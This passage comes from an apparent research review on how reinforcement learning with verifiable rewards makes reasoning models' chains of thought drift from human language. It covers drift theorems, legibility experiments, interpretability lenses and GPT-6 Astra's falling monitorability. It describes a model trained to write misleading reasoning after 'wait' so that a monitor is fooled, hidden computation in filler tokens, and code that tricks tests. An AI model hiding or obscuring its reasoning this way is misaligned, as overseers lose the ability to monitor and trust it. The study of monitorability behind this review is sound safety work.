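where D is the distribution behind the examples and H(D) is its entropy, which training can't change. If the cross-entropy never rises, the model never gets further from D than it was at the start. Human language also lies at a fixed divergence from D. KL divergences don't simply add up as distances do, so the proof uses r, the largest factor by which any text is more probable in human language than in D. A text that the model neglects can weigh at most r times as heavily in the human average as in the average over D. All these quantities are fixed before training begins, and together they give the ceiling.

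The ceiling may be extremely high, because r is a maximum over every possible text. If people write even one sentence a million times as often as it appears in the examples, r is at least a million. SFT on o3's chains of thought would also have a finite ceiling, yet it would still teach a model to write "marinade". The proof also requires that the model predict new texts from D no worse than before, which fails when the model memorizes its examples during a long SFT run. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorems compare only the greatest possible drift, so a given SFT run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

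### Does a cap on drift cap the reward?

The remaining theorem has the most serious implications for safety. Sullivan and Koller prove that for every cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. They infer that developers who want better models must accept more drift and chains of thought that are harder to monitor.

The proof begins with the best possible model, which gives the right answer with probability one. People sometimes give wrong answers and this model never does, so its drift is infinite and exceeds any finite cap. Mixing a little of this perfect model into the best model within a given cap produces a model that earns more reward. No model within the cap can earn more than the best one, so the mixture's drift must exceed the cap.

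The wording of the chain never enters this argument. The divergence over pairs is the sum of two terms:

KL(pairs) = KL(chains) + E_z [ KL(answers given chain z) ],

with the average taken over human chains. The term for chains can be exactly zero, so that nobody could tell the model's reasoning from a person's, and the total is still infinite if the model never answers wrongly.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one 80% of the time, whichever chain they write. A model writes the same chains with the same frequencies but answers wrongly only 1% of the time. Its drift is

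0.8 · log(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.43.

The table extends the example to other error rates.

| Model's wrong answers | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as among people | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| One in a million | 0.999999 | 2.26 |
| None | 1 | Infinite |

All five models write the same chains of thought, but by this definition the model that errs once in a thousand answers has drifted further than the one that writes gibberish half of the time. The table also shows that the loss of reward can be small, since a cap of 0.43 nats limits the reward to 0.99 and a cap of 0.88 nats limits it to 0.999. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steeply reward rises with drift, and expect this to depend on the task.

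The theorem no longer holds if the order of the two distributions is reversed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a lemma about sampling from a distribution and keeping only the correct outputs. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the original, with the new distribution first. Applied to human language, this means collecting what people write and discarding the wrong answers, so everything that remains is correct and written by people. In the example, its reversed divergence from human language is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, so a cap of 0.22 would not reduce the reward. For a problem that one person in a thousand solves, the divergence is 6.9 nats for the whole text, or less than 0.01 per token in a chain of 1,000 tokens.

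Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They grant that the divergence could come entirely from the answers but argue that this would still be language drift. They imagine a task so hard that people mostly write wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. They say that if a model wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly, its words could no longer have their original meaning.

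The reply works for the case it describes. If a chain ends with "so the total is 12" and the model answers 15, a person who trusts the chain will be misled. One of the models in their experiment came close to this. In the problem, Lily had made 50 friends and Amy 20 more than Lily, and the model had to find how many they had together. It wrote "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100 friends", added 20 and gave the right answer, 120. Doubling Lily's number and adding Amy's extra 20 is a valid method, so "Lily's total friends" may have acquired a new meaning, or it may have been a harmless slip. Researchers would have to check whether the model used the phrase the same way on other problems to know which.

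But a model can also improve by writing correct reasoning more often, and nothing in the reply explains why that reasoning should be hard to read. The few people who solve a hard problem explain it in ordinary language. A model that always wrote as they do would write very differently from the average person, but people could follow it. A new proof of an open problem can be written in standard mathematical English. The theorem doesn't depend on the tasks being hard either, since the divergence is infinite for any question that people occasionally get wrong. It proves that a model can't match people's distribution of answers and also beat their accuracy. Only experiments can settle whether readable reasoning reduces reward.

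### Limits on drift in practice

Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on this theorem, though they plan one. They cite DeepSeek's R1 ablation as consistent with it, but the slight loss in that ablation may have had other causes. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and compared several ways of keeping the model close to its starting point.

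In the tandem method, the model being trained writes each solution together with a frozen copy of the original model. At every word boundary, a coin toss decides which of them writes next. A program checks the joint answer, and GRPO updates the model being trained only on the words it wrote. If that model slips into a shorthand that its frozen partner can't continue, the pair is more likely to fail. Facebook's fixed negotiating partner served a similar purpose, but here the partner can take over mid-sentence.

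In the table, accuracy is the share of problems that a trained model solves at least once in four attempts. The next column gives the share of this accuracy that the trained model keeps when it alternates reasoning steps with the original model. The last column measures how poorly the original model predicts each token of the trained model's reasoning, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy alone | Share kept with partner | Surprise per token (nats) |
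|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 55.2% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 50.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The strong KL penalty made the reasoning more predictable but lowered accuracy by more than five points. GRPO stopped at step 120 instead of step 200 was equally predictable and scored three points higher, so predictability didn't require so large a loss. Tandem training was nearly as predictable, and its accuracy was within the margin of error of ordinary GRPO's. The penalty seems to have been an inefficient way to limit drift, as it was in Lu and colleagues' translation game.

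Jiao and colleagues also looked at which tokens each model overused. After ordinary GRPO, these were mostly report formatting, such as headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. After tandem training, they were phrases that connect one step to the next. The results come from a single four-billion-parameter model, and the margins of error, about two points for accuracy, reflect the choice of test problems and not variation between training runs. How predictable the text is to an earlier version of the model is also only an indirect measure of how well a person could follow it.

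Two other papers report gains in readability with no loss of accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded. A language-consistency reward reversed the drop without reducing accuracy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested a reward that combined accuracy with how much the answer depended on the reasoning and whether a separate verifier could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Both of the added measures improved, and accuracy held up. None of these experiments contradicts the theorem, which requires only a tiny loss near perfect accuracy. They suggest that when a model is well below perfect accuracy, developers can often make its reasoning more readable with little or no loss of accuracy.

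### New tasks and behavior sharpening

The theorems describe what RLVR allows, and Sullivan and Koller offer a hypothesis about when drift happens. If the base model can already solve a task some of the time, RLVR can make the successful behavior more frequent, which they call behavior sharpening, and the language should change little. If the base model can't do the task, training has to find new behavior, and they expect new uses of language to emerge as a side effect.

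They base the claim about sharpening on RL's Razor, the principle that RL tends to reach the solution closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with RL kept almost all their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost much of theirs. Models forgot more the further they had moved from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task.

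To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two learned from the model's own outputs and two from fixed examples, and in each pair one method also used wrong answers as negative examples. Both methods that learned from the model's own outputs kept the model close to its starting point, with or without negative examples. A model that learns from its own samples can only shift probability among things it already writes.

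The finite ceiling for SFT applies to one fixed set of examples, but a developer can choose examples as unusual as they like. The ceiling therefore doesn't rule out Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that SFT can end up arbitrarily far from the base model. The two papers also measure distance from different points, one from human language and the other from the starting model.

A small calculation shows how ordinary language can survive under this principle. Suppose a model reasons in English 99% of the time and gets the right answer in half of those cases. The other 1% of the time, it uses a shorthand that always succeeds. Keeping only the correct chains raises the shorthand's share to 0.01/(0.495 + 0.01), or about 2%. The always-correct distribution nearest to the original model is therefore still 98% English, even though the shorthand was twice as reliable. The model can reach that distribution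 only by learning to write the correct English chains without the incorrect ones. If it can't, English will keep failing half of the time and reward will favor the shorthand. This makes the hypothesis plausible, because a model is more likely to be able to improve its existing reasoning on a familiar task.

Sullivan and Koller support the claim that RLVR can produce new behavior by citing *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, which found new behavior in models trained for a long time on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. Researchers disagree about how common this is. To test for it, they usually give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If it succeeds even once, a later improvement may be sharpening. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that RLVR made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts,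 but more problems became unsolvable as training went on. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a clearer case of new ability. In 512 attempts, a model that works with images and text never found its way through mazes with two turns, but after RLVR it succeeded about 10% of the time.

RL can't reinforce a success that never occurs, so a model needs an intermediate step to learn to solve problems it never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model better at simple subtasks it can already solve, and that the model then combines them into longer solutions. The length of training may also explain part of the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that early training can narrow what a model can do, while prolonged training can extend it.

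This research looks at which problems are solved, not at wording, so it supports only half of the hypothesis. A model can find a new route through a maze while the words for left and right keep their meanings. Jiao and colleagues mention a more suggestive case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used its own algebraic shorthand to plan moves in the unfamiliar puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. That shows new notation on a new kind of task, but not whether the notation arose because training had required new behavior.

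The hypothesis fits less well with an experiment from an earlier section, in which Llama-3.2-3B switched to English on Ukrainian word problems. The model could already solve more than half of these problems before RLVR, and much of its improvement could have been sharpening. Sullivan and Koller cite human code-switching as a reason to doubt that language mixing is always genuine drift, but a model's language can evidently change a great deal on a task it can already partly do.

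### The experiment on three small models

To test the hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller needed a task that was new to some models and familiar to others. They used the GSM8K word problems and three models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model with SFT on GSM8K's written solutions and with a variant of GRPO that rewarded correct answers. After searching for the best settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

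After answering a problem, the base models kept generating and answering new ones until they hit the length limit. The scoring program took the last answer it found, so it could mark a response wrong even when the first answer was correct. Sullivan and Koller therefore recorded both the first and last answers. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

| Model | Base: first of several answers right | Base: last answer right | After RLVR | After SFT |
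|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Qwen was already solving many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain from RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma began with combined scores of 8% and 3% and improved about threefold and fourfold. Training may simply have made rare successes common, so these improvements are weaker evidence than the clear sign of new behavior that Sullivan and Koller call them. GRPO sampled 64 or 128 attempts at each problem, and a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64. Counting the problems that the base models never solved in several hundred attempts would have been a better test.

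Sullivan and Koller used legibility as a stand-in for drift and measured it in much the same way as Roytburg and colleagues. They cut each chain at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of its length. Three small chat models read each part without the original question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

The scores below summarize the difference between RLVR and SFT over all ten cuts. A negative score means the RLVR chains were harder to follow. Because the SFT and RLVR models differed in accuracy, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For the last two columns, the readers were the other four models of the same type with the same kind of training.

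| Model | Outside readers, best checkpoints | Outside readers, similar accuracy | Sibling readers, best checkpoints | Sibling readers, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

As the hypothesis predicts, RLVR chains were harder to follow than SFT chains for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. The compared models had similar accuracy, so the gap is unlikely to have arisen only from RLVR models being worse at the problems.

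The size of the effect is unclear because each score is the area under a curve of differences, and Sullivan and Koller don't state its units. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 0.9, Llama's −0.24 means an average gap of 27 percentage points. If the axis counts the cuts, the gap is less than three points. The smaller figure seems more likely, since on the 0-to-0.9 axis Qwen's 0.56 would mean an average gap of 62 points, even though the earliest cuts contain too little text to guess from.

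The printed examples show mild drift. Asked what a dog's grooming costs after a discount, the SFT model calculated 100 − 30 = 70 and stopped. The RLVR model called the 100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracted the discount, and only then called the result the cost of the grooming. In another problem, a Llama model trained with RLVR wrote "2 - 25 = 23" instead of 25 − 2. A person can follow both, and Sullivan and Koller say that none of the drift they saw was as illegible as some reasoning from leading models. They also checked that the models used the reasoning they wrote. Replacing a chain of reasoning with one of similar length from another problem greatly lowered the probability of the original answer, by 0.69 on average in one of the Llama RLVR runs.

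The SFT models imitated solutions written by people, so their chains would be expected to be easier to follow. Sullivan and Koller give no legibility scores for the base models, so the result doesn't show whether RLVR made the reasoning less legible or SFT made it more so. Only a loss of legibility under RLVR would be drift from the starting point. The reader models had between half a billion and about one billion parameters, and they may have failed on wording that a person would understand. They also didn't see the question, so a chain that stated the goal early had an advantage unrelated to how human its language was.

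The experiment used one dataset and three models, so it tests the hypothesis only by comparing Qwen with the other two. Qwen was also larger and had different pretraining, and either difference could explain why its language stayed legible. Sullivan and Koller attribute Gemma's smaller gap to its low success rate, which gave GRPO little to reinforce. If that is right, drift should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They could test this by training one model on separate sets of problems that its base version solves often, rarely and never, and tracking legibility in each.

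### Whether separate runs drift apart

Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, because RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models understood each other less well than SFT-trained ones did. If they are right, a developer couldn't rely on a second model with the same training to monitor the first.

Other explanations could also account for the scores. The SFT runs all imitated the same written solutions, which would make their chains easy for one another to read. The RLVR chains were also harder for outside readers, so siblings would find them harder too, even without separate dialects. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap between RLVR and SFT was smaller with siblings than with outsiders. That would fit some shared drift, though the two groups of readers had different prompts. A direct test would have each RLVR model read its own chains as well as its siblings'.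 If the runs had developed separate dialects, each model should follow its own chains much better than the others'.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found that many of the same nonsense tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs that began from the same model with different seeds. The starting model may have made some odd tokens more likely than others. The researchers had raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes improbable tokens more likely, and added a reward for randomness. Nonsense tokens became more common while accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose. These settings were artificial, and at lower temperatures the researchers usually saw few abnormal outputs.

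## Whether the thinking beneath the wording stays human

A reasoning model can stop writing ordinary English in three ways. It can switch to another human language, develop a private code whose words no longer have their dictionary meanings, or do part of the work inside the network and write little about it. A model that switches from Ukrainian to English may still use the same concepts and methods. It is harder to tell whether a model using a private code does, and a reader has no text to judge by when a model writes nothing. Most research on what happens inside models uses ordinary text, so it is only indirect evidence about chains of thought that have drifted.

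### Concepts shared between languages

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to recognizable concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one test, described by Anthropic, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, so the overlap may grow with model size.

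Switching the language a model reasons in can change more than the wording. Wang and colleagues found that forcing Latin script on Hindi puzzles greatly raised accuracy. This can happen even if the model uses the same concepts in every language and puts them into words last, because it reads back everything it writes, and a language it handles poorly can hinder later steps.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went further and altered concepts inside a model to see whether its answers changed. To find the concepts, they developed the Jacobian lens, which uses the average

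J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token position t. The derivative measures how a small change in that list affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a list by J_ℓ and converting the result into tokens gives the words that the list tends to make the model say, at that position or later. The logit lens, which Wang and colleagues used, skips the multiplication and is less reliable in earlier layers.

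When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer, 大. They then replaced the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model answered 长, Chinese for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English in these layers. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the lens can label a pattern only with a token from the model's vocabulary, so even a concept that belonged to no language would get a label from one. But the edit changed the Chinese answer as we would expect if the two languages shared a concept.

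Another test used eight passages in various languages. When researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A model can therefore continue text in a language automatically, separately from the concepts it uses to answer questions. The language it writes in and those concepts need not change together, although the test involved no model whose language had drifted.

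Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these word-linked patterns already exist in the pretrained model and that later training changed when they became active. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine, the pattern for "WARNING" became active in the finished model while it was still reading, but in the pretrained model it became active only once the reply began. The finished model had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. It suggests that the model learned its concepts mainly by predicting text.

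### Reasoning habits in base models

Thinking also involves methods, some of which appear before any training on reward. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. With the same RL training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

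The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. To test whether the habits caused the difference, they gave copies of Llama various kinds of extra training before the same RL.

| Llama's extra training before RL | Accuracy after RL |
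|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Countdown examples showing the habits | Equal to Qwen's or higher |
| Examples showing the habits but reaching wrong answers | Same as with right answers |
| Examples with empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30% to 35% |
| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen's |
| Mathematical web text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

In models that had learned all four habits, RL then made checking and backtracking more frequent, and setting subgoals and working backward rarer. The researchers report no unfamiliar methods, but they studied only small models on a simple game and searched for habits they had chosen in advance, so they could have missed one.

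It is less certain that Qwen learned these habits from people. In a sample of 200,000 mathematical documents, checking and backtracking were infrequent, perhaps because people usually publish finished solutions. Qwen's pretraining data aren't public, and some of its habits could have come from text that other models wrote.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing evaluations such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another without comment until it found the right one. It must still have compared each result with the target in some way, since it stopped at the right one. A classifier that detects checking in the text, such as the one Gandhi and colleagues used, could count this change as the loss of a human habit even though Qwen had only stopped putting its checks into words.

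In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe how two models' reasoning differed, rather than using a fixed list of habits. They then trained a classifier to identify from those descriptions which model wrote a new chain of thought. Across 12 open models, the classifier was right 80% to 100% of the time when the two models differed substantially in size, specialty or base model. Accuracy was lower for models built on the same base, such as QwQ-32B and a Qwen model distilled from R1. That suggests habits of reasoning survive different kinds of later training, but it doesn't show that the models resemble people. One habit does look borrowed from people. Two Qwen models that can't process images would "visualize" a chemical compound by writing out its structural formula, as a chemist might on paper.

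Some researchers doubt that a chain of thought expresses thinking. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the text to words a person mumbles to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that the tokens help a model retrieve something resembling a solution from its training data, whatever the tokens mean. If so, strange wording would not show that a model had stopped thinking like a human, because its readable wording would not have expressed human thinking either.

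Gandhi and colleagues' results partly support him. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, and Kambhampati's laboratory likewise found that incorrect or irrelevant reasoning didn't lower a model's performance on a formal task. But on Countdown, placeholder tokens did almost nothing for Llama, whereas text that showed checking and backtracking doubled its accuracy, so the method expressed in the text mattered at least on that task.

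### Text that models can read and people can't

Drifted text could still express human concepts even if people couldn't follow it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable for people. The models mixed languages, abbreviations, emojis and logical symbols into a notation the researchers call BabelTele. It was far from ordinary prose, as measured by the perplexity of the base model Qwen3-32B, which was 220.8 on the compressed texts, 11.8 on the originals and 11.1 on ordinary summaries.

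University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed texts than from the originals, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. This comparison used only ten texts with three questions each. In a larger test, six models answered 214 questions about texts that one of the six had compressed. With the original texts, they scored between 93.0% and 97.2%.

| Model that compressed the texts | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other five |
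|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.4% | 86.9% to 93.0% |
| GPT | 92.5% | 89.3% to 94.4% |
| Gemini | 88.3% | 79.1% to 84.1% |
| DeepSeek | 78.5% | 77.6% to 88.3% |
| Qwen | 74.3% | 72.0% to 85.5% |
| Kimi | 68.7% | 69.6% to 77.1% |

The low scores probably reflect lost information more than a secret vocabulary. A private code should be clearest to the model that wrote it, but all five other models did at least slightly better than Kimi with Kimi's texts, and four of the five did better than DeepSeek with DeepSeek's. BabelTele seems to work because its parts, such as Chinese words, arrows and emoji, already have meanings in human text, even though combining them is unusual.

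The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning. Zhu and colleagues asked for the notation in a prompt, so it didn't develop through training on reward. The models compressed existing documents in it but didn't have to solve problems in it. They could also reason in their usual way before answering, and this reasoning was often longer when they worked from compressed documents. DeepSeek's average reasoning grew from 473 tokens with the original documents to 2,493 with Kimi's compressed versions. DeepSeek may have been decoding the notation into ordinary language or, as the researchers think likely, searching harder for missing details.

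Models do much worse when a notation removes familiar meanings. *CipherBank*, a 2025 test of classical ciphers, found that GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other models had significant weaknesses in decrypting text. Newer models may do better, and decrypting a message is a different task from reasoning in cipher. Still, a model that struggles to decrypt a message would probably also struggle to build a long argument in cipher.

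Programming languages show a similar pattern. *EsoLang-Bench* found that leading models that scored 85% to 95% on standard coding tests scored between 0% and 11% in obscure languages with little training data. Adding examples to the prompt brought no significant improvement, so seeing the rules of a new notation and a few samples wasn't enough for the models to use it well.

Models can learn a little from context, however. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced some words with others in example tasks. One version of the code was reversible in principle, because each substitute stood for exactly one word, and the other was irreversible. Six models did slightly better with the reversible code on all four datasets. The paper also reports signs that the models decoded the text internally.

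Training can change a model's language more than a prompt can, as when "punk" came to mean "child" for the pair of translating agents. But a model that writes in a trained code may still use ordinary words internally. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites work by Ching Fang and Samuel Marks, who used the logit lens to reconstruct the hidden reasoning of a model trained to reason in a cipher. A person had chosen that cipher, so every coded word had a known original. A code that developed under reward might contain concepts with no English equivalent, and the logit lens could miss them because it returns vocabulary tokens.

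### Computation that leaves no readable text

A model can also compute without expressing the steps in any language. Baherwani and colleagues told 13 models to answer immediately, without reasoning. In one condition, they placed filler tokens before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about the problem. The table shows accuracy for some of the models on sums with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers.

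| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

The filler may help by giving the network extra computation, as in the 3SUM experiment, but the gain doesn't always come from work on the problem. In one multiplication test with a Qwen model, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from reading the question. The extra tokens may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention. The gains were small compared with those from a written chain of thought.

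Reward did not readily strengthen the effect. When the researchers used RL to train the Qwen model with filler, it came to use certain fillers more, such as color names, but gained no lasting advantage from them. They also tried to make it hide work on one problem inside its written reasoning about another, but it earned the reward in easier ways, such as padding the text. These results come from one model, but they suggest that reward for correct answers doesn't automatically move reasoning out of the visible text.

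A model can follow human methods even when it doesn't write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the Jacobian lens's list at later and later layers, the order in which a person would work them out. In 50 questions with one unstated step, the researchers replaced the model's concept for that step with another. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but 6 when they replaced "spider" with "ant". Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

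The lens finds patterns connected to words, so it can't measure how much thinking has no such connection. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. But Anthropic reports that suppressing the most active ones reduced performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, while the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. The reasoning in these tests therefore depended heavily on concepts that have names, even when the model didn't name them. A different network, or one trained much longer on reward, might not work this way.

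OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to do more of its work without writing it down. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* cites OpenAI's finding that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than earlier models and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Britain's AI minister said the country's AI Safety Institute had found that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning. He added that the reasoning it did write was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret, so its wording may be changing too.

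Whether Astra does this through recurrent computation is unconfirmed. An ordinary model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it has to write down intermediate results to carry out a long sequence of dependent steps. A recurrent model can feed its internal numbers back into the network and continue without choosing a word. Baherwani and colleagues describe research models that do this.

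The OpenAI statements that The Stack reports don't mention recurrence. OpenAI says it is confident that changes to Astra's architecture didn't cause the loss of visible reasoning. It links the loss to a growing ability to perform tasks without first putting them into words. If OpenAI is right, recurrence doesn't explain the loss, even if Astra uses it.

### What a translation into English would show

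A translator could turn R1's Chinese passages into English, and a model could probably expand much of a BabelTele text. A reader could then identify the concepts in the chain, follow its steps and check whether they support the answer. If the translated chain contained subgoals, tests of cases and backtracking from errors, its method would be familiar despite the unfamiliar wording, though the model might not have reached its answer by those steps.

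OpenAI has published something close to such a translation. After one of its models solved a well-known open problem in geometry in 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that the model reasons "like a human would". The released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. It can show that the argument makes sense to mathematicians, but it can't show how human the original reasoning was, because the rewriting could have made it seem more human.

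A translation can also be fluent but wrong. If a model's words have changed meaning, a translator who relies on their usual meanings will mistranslate them, for example by leaving "punk" as "punk". The translator could only guess at o3's most garbled passages, and a capable language model used as the translator might produce a sensible argument that the original never contained.

Even plain English can mislead in this way. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded a model for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead an earlier version of itself. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the first answer as its final one. An ordinary reader would take "wait" to introduce a correction, but here it marked the point after which the text no longer counted toward the answer.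 Translating the text would not reveal this use of the word.

To detect such shifts, researchers could build a glossary from half of a model's chains of thought and test whether it helps readers predict the model's next steps in the other half. They could also use a lens to examine the network's internal activity as the model writes a suspicious word. If the lens showed "child" whenever the model wrote "punk", and replacing that internal pattern with the one for "dog" changed the answer to fit "dog", the model would be using a new word for a familiar concept.

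## Whether a change of language signals a change of values

A model can keep human concepts and still act on priorities that people would reject. Here, a model's values are the choices it tends to make when a choice affects other people or breaks an instruction, such as whether it cheats on a test, reports its failures truthfully or helps someone who wants to do harm. Researchers can't read values from a network, so they infer them from the model's behavior in tests.

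### The inference, step by step

The argument that language drift is a warning about values combines claims from different people. Sullivan and Koller hold that RLVR places no limit on how far a model's language can move. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarize Ajeya Cotra as expecting intense RL to give powerful models misaligned goals. The inference below is based on such claims and does not quote either position.

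1. Pretraining teaches a model human language and humanlike values from the same text. It trains the language at every token, whereas honesty or kindness matters only in some passages.
2. When RL rewarded only correct answers, the language moved, although it was among the most heavily trained patterns in the model.
3. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on honesty or kindness either.
4. Values may therefore move too, perhaps more easily than the language did.

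The second step is weaker than it seems because R1-Zero moved between English and Chinese, both of which it had learned in pretraining. The fourth step assumes that more heavily trained patterns resist change better. But even a heavily trained pattern can be easy to change if the model knows an alternative that works equally well.

One argument against inferring a change of values from a change of language is that wording is a convention. A model that writes the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence loses nothing, because the Chinese word would have served equally well. Replacing the truth with a lie is different, because it leaves the reader believing something false. A defender of the inference can answer that the reward may treat honest work and cheating as interchangeable, just as it does English and Chinese. For example, a program that only runs tests gives full marks both to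 a working solution and to code that tricks the tests into reporting success.

Opponents can also point out that drift in reasoning models appears mainly in the chain of thought, which nobody grades, while final answers mostly stay readable. If grading prevents drift, developers can preserve good conduct by grading it. However, much of the conduct people care about goes ungraded, including what an agent does halfway through a long task.

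Small corrections also restored the language. DeepSeek made R1 readable with filtered examples and a reward for words in the right language. That repair was easy partly because a program can count English words. Honesty is harder to reward, because no program can count honest sentences and a learned grader can be fooled, as happened with OpenAI's summarizer. Repairs also did not always last. The translating agents' English deteriorated as soon as Lu and colleagues stopped correcting it.

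In a comment under the typology of strange chains of thought, 1a3orn cites research suggesting that RL mostly magnifies patterns a model already has. On that view, values learned from people should largely survive. Another commenter warned that readable reasoning guarantees little, because ordinary words could serve as euphemisms for something less harmless. If readable English is a poor guide to a model's values, strange English may also be poor evidence that those values are bad.

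### What happens to a habit that reward ignores

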